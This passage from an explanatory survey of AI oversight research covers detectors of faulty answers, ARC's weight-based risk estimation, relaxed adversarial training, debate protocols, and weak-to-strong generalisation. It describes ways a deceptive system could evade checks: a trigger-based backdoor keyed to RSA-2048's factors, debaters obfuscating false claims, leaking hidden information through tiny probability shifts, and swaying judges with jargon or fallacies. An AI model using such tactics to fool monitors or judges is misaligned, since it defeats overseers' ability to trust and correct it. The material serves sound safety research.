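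The best detector given only trusted examples had an average AUROC across all tasks of about 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. An AUROC does not give the share of faulty answers a detector would catch at a tolerable false-alarm rate. The conversion below estimates that share by assuming that the scores of good and faulty answers follow normal distributions with equal spread.

| AUROC | Faulty answers caught when 1% of good answers raise an alarm |
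|---|---|
| 0.76 | 9% |
| 0.85 | 19% |
| 0.95 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 83% |

By this estimate, the detectors would miss at least four out of five faulty answers. Combining them would not obviously help, because several activation-based detectors made nearly the same distinctions, with correlations of 0.97 or more between their scores. A detector based on changes to the computation was more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply adding its information to the activations did not improve the results.

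Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful where the stakes are low but are not ready for high-stakes use. Their experiment does not refute ARC's proposal, because the detectors measured only whether a model's internals looked unusual, without testing an explanation of its behaviour. But no detector that tests explanations exists yet. Michael Winer of ARC writes in his personal overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), that nobody has turned the proposal into a precise mathematical conjecture. ARC has mostly put the work aside while it studies why models perform well.

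### Predicting behaviour without running it

ARC now concentrates on analysing a system's weights to estimate how often it will fail. Estimating this by sampling takes many runs when failures are rare. If a system fails with probability p, an estimate of p from N random inputs will typically have a relative error of about 1/√(Np). Estimating a failure rate of one in ten million to within about 10% would take a billion runs.

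For a very simple network, a calculation can replace all of these runs. For example, suppose a single ReLU unit has weights of 3 and 4 and two inputs, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted sum then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Since the unit replaces negative sums with 0, its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 2.0. Sampling would need about 21,000 inputs to get within 1% of this figure. The distribution of the weighted sum also gives the chance that the output exceeds 25, about one in 3.5 million, without anyone having to find an input that makes this happen.

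In larger networks, an estimator has to carry such a description from layer to layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple type of network in which each layer feeds the next. The method starts with normally distributed inputs, estimates the distribution of the activations after each layer, and finally estimates the average output. It tracks each distribution's cumulants, which start with the mean and variance and go on to describe finer details of its shape. Tracking more cumulants usually makes the final estimate more accurate.

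ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes outperforming random sampling as its new central goal. This goal is based on the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that for every type of network, some method based on the weights does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, white-box methods had beaten simple sampling at estimating small probabilities before the team turned to random MLPs.

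#### Why the estimate must not extrapolate

ARC calls an estimator mechanistic if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour it has seen. Winer illustrates this with the share of whole numbers up to 2^30 that have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. If someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and finds that 530 do, sampling would put the share at 53%. A mechanistic estimator might start by assuming that the share is one half and that each number is independent of the others. Finding 530 instead of the expected 500 would then change the estimate only for the numbers checked, so the overall estimate would move from 50% to about 50.000003%.

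The accuracy of a mechanistic estimate is limited by its starting assumptions, but the method has an advantage over sampling when an AI system's behaviour may be misleading. Training has shaped the system to look good on the inputs that developers examine. Good behaviour on 3,000 of those inputs counts as evidence about all the others in sampling, but not in mechanistic estimation, which has to find the reason for good behaviour in the weights.

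#### Which parts exist

ARC hopes to monitor a system throughout its training, record the structure that training adds to the weights, and use this record to improve the estimator. The estimator would then calculate a quantity such as the probability of a catastrophe. Developers would train the system until this estimate was acceptably low, but most parts of this plan have not been developed yet.

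| Part of the plan | State in 2026, according to Winer |
|---|---|
| Estimators that work from the weights | They outperform sampling for some random networks |
| Ways to find and record the structure that training adds | There are candidate ideas, but no substantial example that ARC fully understands |
| Ways to handle realistic inputs | ARC has identified technical questions but done little work on them |
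| A definition of good outcomes | ARC has spent very little time on this recently |
| Detection of outputs that look good for the wrong reason (optional) | ARC has mostly put this aside |

The existing theorem about MLPs does not give developers what they need. It concerns the average output of wide networks, and it guarantees accuracy on average over random weights. A developer needs the probability of a rare output from one particular trained network. ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd, also uses random MLPs.

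Structure in trained weights can make an estimate badly wrong. Suppose a system fails only when two internal conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in 1,000. An estimator that treats them as independent predicts one failure per million inputs. If training has linked the conditions so they always occur together, the true rate is one in 1,000. The estimator needs information about the link, which ARC calls advice. ARC assumes that whenever an estimate fails badly, some structure explains why, but it has no general way to describe or use that structure. Winer says continued failure to find good simple examples would be a serious warning sign for the programme.

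ARC wants to gather the advice during training because obfuscation could hide the structure of a finished network. Winer argues that watching the structure form may be the only way to avoid this problem. This advice could also give the evaluator access to what the system has learned. If the system learned that a new refrigerant would destroy the ozone layer, that fact would enter the estimator's advice. A plan to use the refrigerant would then raise the estimated risk even if no human knew the chemistry. This would address Christiano and colleagues' worry that training can acquire knowledge no human understands, but it assumes that ARC can record everything relevant that a system learns.

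Analyzing a system's weights cannot show what inputs it will receive in use, such as how many users will ask for help with homework. ARC is willing to learn this from samples, because users have not been trained to deceive the developer. It insists on a mechanistic analysis only for the system itself.

Even with a perfect estimator, developers would have to define the failure whose probability it estimates. That may be manageable for the theft of a diamond. For a subtly biased forecast, they would need a mathematical rule that separates making the world better from making people believe it is better. Winer calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. Until someone supplies such a rule, the estimator would mainly help with failures that people can define but rarely observe.

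### Checking descriptions of inputs

An older proposal, relaxed adversarial training, also tries to judge behaviour on inputs that nobody can run. In ordinary adversarial training, one system or person searches for inputs that make another system misbehave, and training penalises the misbehaviour. The search fails if nobody can produce the dangerous input. The main example in Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), which builds on a suggestion of Paul Christiano's, is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody knows. A system could behave well until it sees the factors, which it could recognise at once by multiplying them together. No tester could show it the factors, so it would start to misbehave only after somebody published them.

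Relaxed adversarial training lets the adversary describe an input instead of producing it. The adversary might propose "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how likely such an input is in use, and how likely the system is to behave unacceptably if it arrives. The penalty in training is

P(input fits the description) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given that it fits)

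Suppose one input in a million will contain the factors, and the overseer thinks the system has a 90% chance of misbehaving on such an input. The penalty is the product of the two probabilities, 0.9 in a million. If one input in 100 asks for medical advice and the chance of misbehaviour on those inputs is one in 100,000, the penalty for that description is 0.1 in a million, so the adversary would choose the first description. The penalty can never exceed the overall probability of unacceptable behaviour, and it comes close to it when one description covers most of the failures.

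The overseer has to get the 90% figure from the system's internals, because running the system cannot provide it. For example, the overseer might find a part of the network that multiplies numbers in the input and compares the result with RSA-2048. Hubinger therefore regards transparency as the core of the problem, and suggests pursuing it with tools for inspecting a finished model, training that rewards a model for being easy to inspect, and designs that are easier to understand from the start.

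Acceptability is meant to be a modest condition, one that a system should be able to meet all the time without making its main task much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing useful, but deceiving the overseer is not. This makes the overseer's job easier than judging whether every answer is good, which it could not do on hard-to-supervise tasks.

The overseer can also start out uncertain and withhold approval until it has inspected the system's internals and ruled out unacceptable behaviour. It does not have to prove that the system is dangerous. This protects against approving an unacceptable system, but an overseer with poor tools would reject every system. Hubinger therefore considers the most critical condition to be the existence of a system capable enough to be useful and transparent enough to be approved. No one has shown that such a system exists at the level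 of today's largest models.

One reader objected that training on the condition might teach a system only to appear to satisfy it. If the overseer's tools detect 90% of the forms deception could take, training penalises those but not the other 10%. The finished system could then be just as deceptive as before and harder to catch.

Hubinger replied that the condition has to work only until a system becomes deceptive. Before then, the system isn't trying to fool the overseer, so the developer faces only the ordinary problem that training can fit flaws in its signal, which Hubinger thinks is solvable. He hoped to use the condition to enforce a simple property that rules out deception, such as myopia (caring only about the immediate task). If the overseer checks the system often enough, the developer can return to a version from before a fault appeared and retrain from there.

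The reply is right that an unintentional process is easier to guard against than a system that plans to deceive, but unintentional failures are serious too. The reward models of Gao and colleagues and the medical rubrics both stopped tracking true quality when used for training, and nothing in those experiments required an intention to deceive. The reply also depends on the checks working from the start, since a system that became deceptive between two checks could try to mislead every later one. Detectors can lose their value when developers use them as training signals. This could happen in ARC's plan, because its last step trains the system to lower the estimated risk, and the system could do that by exploiting the estimator's errors instead of becoming safer.

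## Helping a weak judge check a strong system

Developers who cannot yet rely on a system's internals can instead give more help to the person or trusted weaker AI model that judges its work. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let such a judge reliably supervise a stronger system. Like reward modelling, these methods depend on the premise that checking an answer can take much less work than producing it.

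The premise holds for multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, A and B, takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. If a system claims that the result is C, a judge can choose a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about three million multiplications. A wrong C passes this test at most half the time. After 20 rounds with fresh lists, the chance of accepting a wrong C is below one in a million, and the judge has done about 6% as many multiplications as the ordinary method requires. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites this test, which goes back to Freivalds, as a check whose error rate the judge knows in advance, however the system behaves.

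The premise fails for some very simple questions. Suppose a system has read a million ballots and claims that the number of "yes" votes is odd. One misread ballot reverses the answer, so a judge working alone cannot tell whether the claim is true without recounting every ballot.

### Critique, decomposition and debate

In critique, a second model looks for faults in an answer, and the judge decides only whether each objection is right. A referee told that one line of a proof has the wrong sign can check that line without first reading the other forty pages. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. They also cite a 2024 study in which a language model's explanations helped people check facts faster but made them more likely to accept convincing errors. A critique is useful only if the critic finds the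 flaw and the judge can recognise it.

Decomposition splits a question into smaller ones. For example, to find out whether the total number of "yes" votes is odd, one can ask the same question about each half of the ballots. The total is odd if the number is odd in one half and even in the other. Splitting saves no work by itself, because somebody still has to answer every part.

Debate uses an opponent to choose which part to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge, whose verdict rewards the winner. In the ballot example, the first debater states whether the count is odd or even in each half of the ballots. If the overall claim is false, at least one of these two statements is false, and an opponent who has counted the ballots knows which. The opponent disputes that half, the first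 debater splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single ballot. The judge looks at that ballot and declares a winner.

A debate about software can narrow in the same way. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine a system that submits a large set of changes to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first system responds by tracing, step by step, what the function does with that input. The opponent disputes only one step, where the function relies on a library of ready-made code, and says the library behaves differently from what the trace shows. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent answers that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. The judge then only has to look up which version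 is installed.

If the opponent is right about the version, the judge has found a fault without understanding the program. The judge learns less if the opponent is wrong, because the program may contain another fault that the opponent missed, so a verdict in favour of the program is only as reliable as the opponent's search.

### What two debaters add in theory

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to show how far debate might extend what a judge can check. They model the judge as an algorithm limited to polynomial time. Alone, it can settle only the problems it can solve in that time. If one system gives it a written solution, it can also confirm answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a conference timetable without clashes. With two optimal debaters, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems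 that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

Many questions about games belong to this class. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of 100 moves, where players alternate and have two options at each move. The answer depends on 2^100 possible games, or about 10^30. A written strategy would not obviously help the judge, because it might need a reply to each of the 2^50 ways the opponent could play. But if two perfect players play once, the first player wins exactly when they can force a win, so the judge only has to see who won. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone, though nobody has proved it.

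A classic theorem shows that a single untrusted system, without a second debater, can also prove any PSPACE claim to such a judge through an interactive proof. The theorem applies when the judge has the whole computation in mathematical form. In AI oversight, however, some steps may require asking a person whether a paragraph is misleading, and nobody can write out how the person decides. Theorists model such a person as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that the result about debate still holds when a computation consults an oracle, but the classic result about a single system does not carry over.

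It is unrealistic to assume optimal debaters, since an honest debater might need exponentially many steps to find the right reply. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the full argument in a form that people could judge. For the software changes, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, so the debaters would lose much of the advantage of focusing on one disputed point.

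### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified a weakness of recursive debate now known as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into parts so that both debaters know one part is false but neither can tell which.

A dishonest debater can obfuscate by hiding a false claim among many true ones. Suppose a debater claims that RSA-2048, the number from Hubinger's example whose factors nobody knows, is prime. The opponent knows this is false, because a fast test can show that a number has factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater divides the possible smaller factors into 1,000 groups, each equally likely to contain the real one, and claims of each group that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. An honest opponent who has to challenge one of them will pick a true one 99.9%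 of the time, and the judge will then see the dishonest debater defend it successfully. The judge could run the fast test here, but many questions have no such shortcut. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscation also arose naturally in earlier experiments.

Their remedy is prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each one a probability. The prover then has to choose a subclaim and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can find a mistake in the probabilities, the estimator wins.

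In the RSA example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 subclaims a probability of 99.9%. The prover can't identify which group contains the factor either, so it can't point to a clearly wrong figure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as the prover. Their proof constructs the estimator by having the prover play repeatedly against itself.

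The same rule can defeat an honest prover. If the number were prime, all 1,000 subclaims would be true, but an estimator could still give each one a probability of 99.9%. The prover would have to win the debate over an error of a tenth of a percentage point. The theorem therefore guarantees success for an honest prover only if the prover has a stable argument, which is roughly one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly.

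An argument of 1,000 independent steps, all of which must be right, has a 37% chance of being right if each step has a 99.9% chance, and a 90% chance if each step has a 99.99% chance. Few human judges could tell 99.9% confidence in a step from 99.99%. A program with many overlapping tests supports a more stable argument, because the tests together can be convincing even if any one of them is doubtful.

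Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust conclusions that depend very precisely on many imprecise judgements. This is sensible for a claim that a system is safe to deploy, but it may be too strict for long mathematical proofs, which are often correct even though a single bad step would ruin them. The protocol wrongly rejects a correct claim if the prover can't find a stable argument for it, though one such argument is enough. Its protection against accepting false claims doesn't depend on stability.

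An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in its main theorem. Three researchers found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version lists them as co-authors.

### Doing without an honest opponent

All these forms of debate require one side to argue honestly and be about as capable as the other. That is a strong assumption for two systems from the same developer, which may share the same faults, as AI judges often do. In 2026 several groups of theorists looked for ways to check a single untrusted system.

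They cannot succeed for every computation that consults an oracle. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof of this by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, and explain it with computations like the ballot count. If the result depends on every one of a million answers, a judge with only one untrusted system has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore focus on robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small share ε of the oracle's answers change. For example, if 60% of voters said "yes", the question of whether most did is robust, because changing 5% of the ballots cannot alter the result.

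Their simplest protocol for these cases has three steps:

1. The system carries out the computation, records every oracle answer it used, and sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record.
2. It proves that the claimed result follows from the recorded answers.
3. The judge picks entries at random, the system reveals them, and the judge puts the same questions to the oracle.

The fingerprint stops the system from changing the record once it learns which entries the judge picked. If the claimed result is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. With ε = 1%, a judge who checks 200 random entries misses all the wrong ones at most 13% of the time, and one who checks 700 misses them all less than 0.1% of the time. These numbers do not grow with the length of the record. Chen and colleagues also show that one question is enough if the oracle's answers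 follow a suitably simple algebraic formula. Any database can be extended into this form, but human judgement seems to fit it less naturally.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, avoid cryptography by relying on developers' control of the machine that runs an AI system. The judge saves the system's state, asks about one entry, restores the saved state and asks about another. The system cannot tailor its second answer to the first question because restoring the state removes all trace of that question. The guarantee holds even against a system with unlimited computing power, but it fails if the system can store information somewhere the judge does not restore.

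Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on a vote about which digit an image shows. Each vote came from a classifier that saw only six pixels of the image, and the largest computation used 67 million votes. The judge had to check between 74 and 80 of them, whatever the total. These computations typically tolerated about 31% wrong answers, so each check had at least a 31% chance of exposing a false result, and the chance of missing it 76 times in a row is below one in a trillion. But they concede that a judge could have settled a simple majority without the system's help by sampling about as many votes. They also selected images that gave robust results. The test therefore shows that the protocol runs efficiently, but it gives no evidence that realistic oversight tasks are robust.

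*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) replaces both the honest opponent and robustness with trust in whoever answers the oracle's questions. That person or laboratory digitally signs each answer, and the judge can verify a short proof that the result follows from properly signed answers. The system cannot forge signatures, so real experts have to give every answer the computation uses. The protocol would therefore save them no time, though it could save the judge a great deal.

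#### The judge still needs the instructions

Chen and colleagues acknowledge a limitation that matters more for AI oversight than any of these trade-offs. In their model, the judge has a description of the computation and lacks only the time to carry it out. But for many tasks that developers want AI systems to do, such as forecasting events twenty years ahead, nobody has a procedure that would give the right answer even with enough time. Chen and colleagues leave open how to design protocols for such tasks.

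The theorems about debate also assume a description, either of the computation or of what would count as a proof. That description is one sentence for the million ballots, but to determine whether a system is aligned, it would have to specify which observations and judgements settle the matter. Zhang and colleagues point out that the oracle's answers are also correct by definition in these models. If experts share a blind spot, even a perfect protocol will produce the verdict that their mistaken judgements imply.

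#### A correct verdict can carry other information

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win with accurate statements and still pursue a hidden aim. Suppose a debater is arguing, correctly, that a bridge is unsafe. It could prove this with several kinds of evidence, and it picks the pieces that suggest poor maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict about the bridge but may also form a view about who is to blame, which nobody debated.

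Their theorem concerns the 2023 debate protocol, in which a debater reports a probability at each step and the opponent can challenge it. The debater moves every report up or down by a tiny amount Δ, depending on a hidden fact. An honest opponent cannot reliably distinguish such a small shift from ordinary error, so the debater's chance of winning barely changes. The information about the hidden fact still accumulates and, over T steps, is at least proportional to

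h × min(1, Δ²T)

where h measures how uncertain the fact was at the start. In this protocol, the range of shifts that the theorem shows to be safe for the debater ends at about 0.04 percentage points or lower. Leaving the unknown constant aside, Δ²T then reaches 1 only after about six million steps.

This makes the leak look slow, but a debater who chooses between whole pieces of evidence could convey much more with each choice. The theorem measures only what the messages reveal, not whether a judge would notice the information or change a belief because of it. Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also challenge the average error over a window of W steps, which makes persistent shifts detectable at a level smaller by a factor of √W. With a window of 10,000 steps, the detectable shift is 100 times smaller, but the judge has to do more work. A debater could still select evidence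 in other ways.

### What happened when researchers tried it

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate only on images of handwritten digits. Two agents took turns revealing pixels to a classifier that could not see the rest of the image, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The researchers said that people would have to test debates in ordinary language before anyone knew whether the method worked.

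Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system or person argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of these studies, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the errors with human consultants arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. The comparison favours debate more than ordinary use might, since a good AI system would argue for a wrong answer much less than half the time.

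A judge also has to keep up as systems improve. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated oversight as a contest and measured ability with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. They estimated how often oversight would succeed when the strongest system was 400 points above the weakest overseer in general ability, allowing for several levels of oversight in between. In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% of the available points.

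| Oversight game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The success rates fell further when the system under oversight was stronger. The rates are estimates from fitted curves, and success means something different in each game, so they do not show that debate is five times as reliable as looking for backdoors. The results suggest that a developer should measure how wide a gap between judge and system a method can tolerate, because a method that works today may stop working if the system improves and the judge does not.

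The newest experiment with human judges, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), tested whether debaters can win through style. Language models debated four detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit first impressions, add length, use technical jargon or include logical fallacies. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose the guilty suspect, with a small bonus for being right.

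The manipulations moved verdicts towards the side they favoured by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would otherwise choose the culprit 60% of the time, a shift of that size would reduce this to about 51% when the manipulation favoured accusing the innocent suspect, and raise it to about 69% when it favoured accusing the culprit. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

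The design may have made the effect larger than it would be in practice. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and had pushed none the other way. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never had a chance to point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. A trained opponent would have strong reason to do both, but training could also lead a debater to find better manipulations than the researchers did, since a training signal with a consistent bias of several points would reward using them. The experiment had no group that judged the stories without a debate, so it does not show whether debate helped or hurt people's judgments overall.

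### When the smaller questions are still matters of judgement

The library version and the single ballot are easy to judge because they have plain answers. Many important questions may never break down into parts that simple. If two systems debate whether a new model is safe to release, they may end up disagreeing about whether a particular test resembles real use, which an expert might find no easier to judge than the original question. Zhang and colleagues exclude claims without a definite truth value from their theory.

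Splitting an argument into steps can make it harder to judge. In experiments from 2020, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Defenders of decomposition can reply that each smaller question only has to be easier to judge than the whole, even if it is not objective or certain. Zhang and colleagues make this precise for a person who checks an AI system's claim through a series of small tests and rejects it at the first failure. Suppose each test would expose a false claim half the time, and the person misreads 2% of the results.

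| Number of tests | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 98% |
| 5 | 3% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 67% |

Adding tests makes the person less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. If the person's time is fixed, adding tests also leaves less time for each, so the person misreads them more often. A series of tests is therefore better than one overall judgement only if each test is enough easier than that judgement to outweigh these added errors.

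That margin can be large. If a judge is right about the whole question 60% of the time, and the answer depends on five independent subquestions, the judge has to be right about each one more than 90% of the time to do better. With 20 subquestions, the figure is about 97.5%. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations with an AI model in place of the human checker. The answers that the checker accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

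Debate reduces this burden because the judge has to settle only the subquestion the debaters still dispute. A judge who is right about 85% of the subquestions might then reach the right verdict in 85% of debates. But this assumes that the disputed subquestion is typical. A dishonest debater will try to steer the dispute towards the 15% the judge gets wrong, and an honest opponent has to be able to steer it elsewhere.

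## Generalising from tasks that can be checked

Debate and related methods help a judge assess questions that would otherwise be too hard. A developer could instead train an evaluator only on tasks that people can judge, and rely on it to judge correctly on tasks that they can't. An evaluator that has learned to find mistakes in school algebra may have learned something about mistakes in general, and might then find one in a proof that no referee can follow.

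This hope depends on what large models have learned before anyone trains them as evaluators. A model that can write complicated software probably already represents whether a program does what the user asked. Training would then only have to get the model to use this information, and a few examples might be enough, even if they are imperfect.

Researchers distinguish two versions of the idea. In easy-to-hard generalisation, the labels are correct but cover only easier tasks, as when a developer trains a judge of mathematical research on textbook problems. In weak-to-strong generalisation, the labels cover the target task but some are wrong, as when the developer trains the judge on referees' fallible verdicts about new research. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the second term.

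### Correct labels on easier tasks

Early results were encouraging. Hase and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), compared models trained on easy questions with models trained on hard ones. On hard test questions, easy training data recovered 70–100% of the improvement that hard training data gave over no supervision. But the benefit sometimes began to shrink when the test questions were much harder than the training questions. The models may also have seen some of the hard questions and answers before the experiment.

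Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested evaluators directly. They trained reward models only on solutions to competition mathematics problems of difficulty levels 1 to 3, then used them to score solutions to problems of all five levels. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of the test problems when it wrote 1,024 solutions to each and an evaluator's scores helped to select the answer. A majority vote among 256 solutions solved about 46%, so the evaluator seems to have helped, although some of the difference may come from the larger number of solutions. A smaller model trained by reinforcement learning against such an evaluator did better than models trained on answers from all five levels.

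Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They used the past results of thousands of models to sort the questions in six test sets into ten groups by difficulty, then trained models on one group and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring groups and sometimes made a model worse on groups that were much easier or harder.

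These results are compatible with those of Sun's team, because Kordi and colleagues trained models to produce answers by imitating examples, and evaluating answers may generalise better than producing them. The training method also matters. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on small problems helped with larger ones under every method tested except plain imitation.

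Kordi and colleagues also found that what people consider difficult is often a poor guide to what is difficult for models. In one set of mathematics problems, those with more reasoning steps tended to be harder for models (a correlation of 0.49), but in another there was almost no relationship (−0.08). A developer who trains an evaluator on tasks that people find easy to check therefore doesn't know how far it has to generalise.

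Success on moderately difficult tasks can be misleading. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles, with difficulty rated by how well human players did. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1500 or higher, well beyond the difficulty of their training data, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, or slightly worse. If people had been able to check puzzles only up to 1500, the training would have appeared to work on every test available to them.

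### Faulty labels on the target task

To study weak-to-strong generalisation, Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the system that people cannot check. The models came from the GPT-4 family, which is now long outdated. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train the small model on correct labels and have it label new examples.
2. Train the large model, called the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones.
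3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could do.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 78% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 18 of the 30 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.6. A student that only imitated its supervisor would score 0.

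The team tried 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers, chess puzzles, and the reward modelling used for ChatGPT, in which a model predicts which of two answers people prefer.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own verdicts |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size | Training a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before |
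| Reward modelling | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | First training the student on the text of the conversations, without the preferences |

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the result was weakest for reward modelling, the task closest to what an evaluator has to do. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to systems more capable than people. They measured only the accuracy of the reward models and did not train a system against them, so they did not test whether the improvement holds under optimisation pressure.

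The most effective remedy on the language tasks changed what the student learned from. Its training target became

(1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict

where α rose to as much as 0.75 during training. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% probability of being correct, but the student leans towards accepting it. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so training pushes the student towards accepting the answer despite its supervisor. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It works only if the student's own verdicts are mostly right, and none of the remedies worked well on all three kinds of task.

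A student with a high PGR can also still make the errors that matter most for subtle misalignment. In the example with a ceiling of 90%, a student with 89.5% accuracy has a PGR of 0.98. The remaining half a percentage point could consist entirely of one kind of dangerous case that the supervisor always approved.

### Which mistakes a student copies

A student can outperform its supervisor only by disagreeing with it, and training discourages some disagreements more than others. The supervisor's random mistakes tend to cancel out, but its systematic ones do not, as with the evaluators trained on reviewers' verdicts about proofs. For example, if a supervisor rejects every program longer than 500 lines, the student can learn that rule, and training penalises it for accepting a long program that works.

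Burns and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct labels in different ways while keeping the error rate the same. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. When the errors all fell on the longest questions, students quickly learned to reproduce them. With a real weak model's mistakes, students often improved at first and then began to copy them. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required correct labels.

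In the most extreme test, the team wrote the supervisor's verdict into every question, so the student could simply copy it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence method, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05.

In the ordinary experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. This trend is encouraging, but it may not hold when the supervisors are people. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing but have had little practice at predicting the errors of smaller models. A very capable model could therefore easily become a human simulator, reporting what a person would conclude. Burns and colleagues accept that their results may be too optimistic for this reason.

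The students may also have been trained on human answers to similar questions before the experiment, which would make the right answers easier to elicit than knowledge that no human has. The team partly addressed this by testing image models trained on unlabelled pictures. A student trained by a supervisor with 56.6% accuracy reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. Weak-to-strong generalisation evidently doesn't require earlier training on human examples of the task, though people can easily check what a picture shows.

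### AI agents look for better methods

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train a student model on faulty labels (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. The labels came from a supervisor, an open model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was an open model with 4 billion. Both models had to predict which of two chat answers people preferred, a task much like the reward modelling that had gone badly in 2023.

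Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 within five days. They used 800 agent-hours in total, which cost about $18,000.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, combined the supervisor's label with the student's initial opinion. Suppose the student thinks there is an 80% chance that people prefer answer A, but the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such questions, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of

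(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 73%

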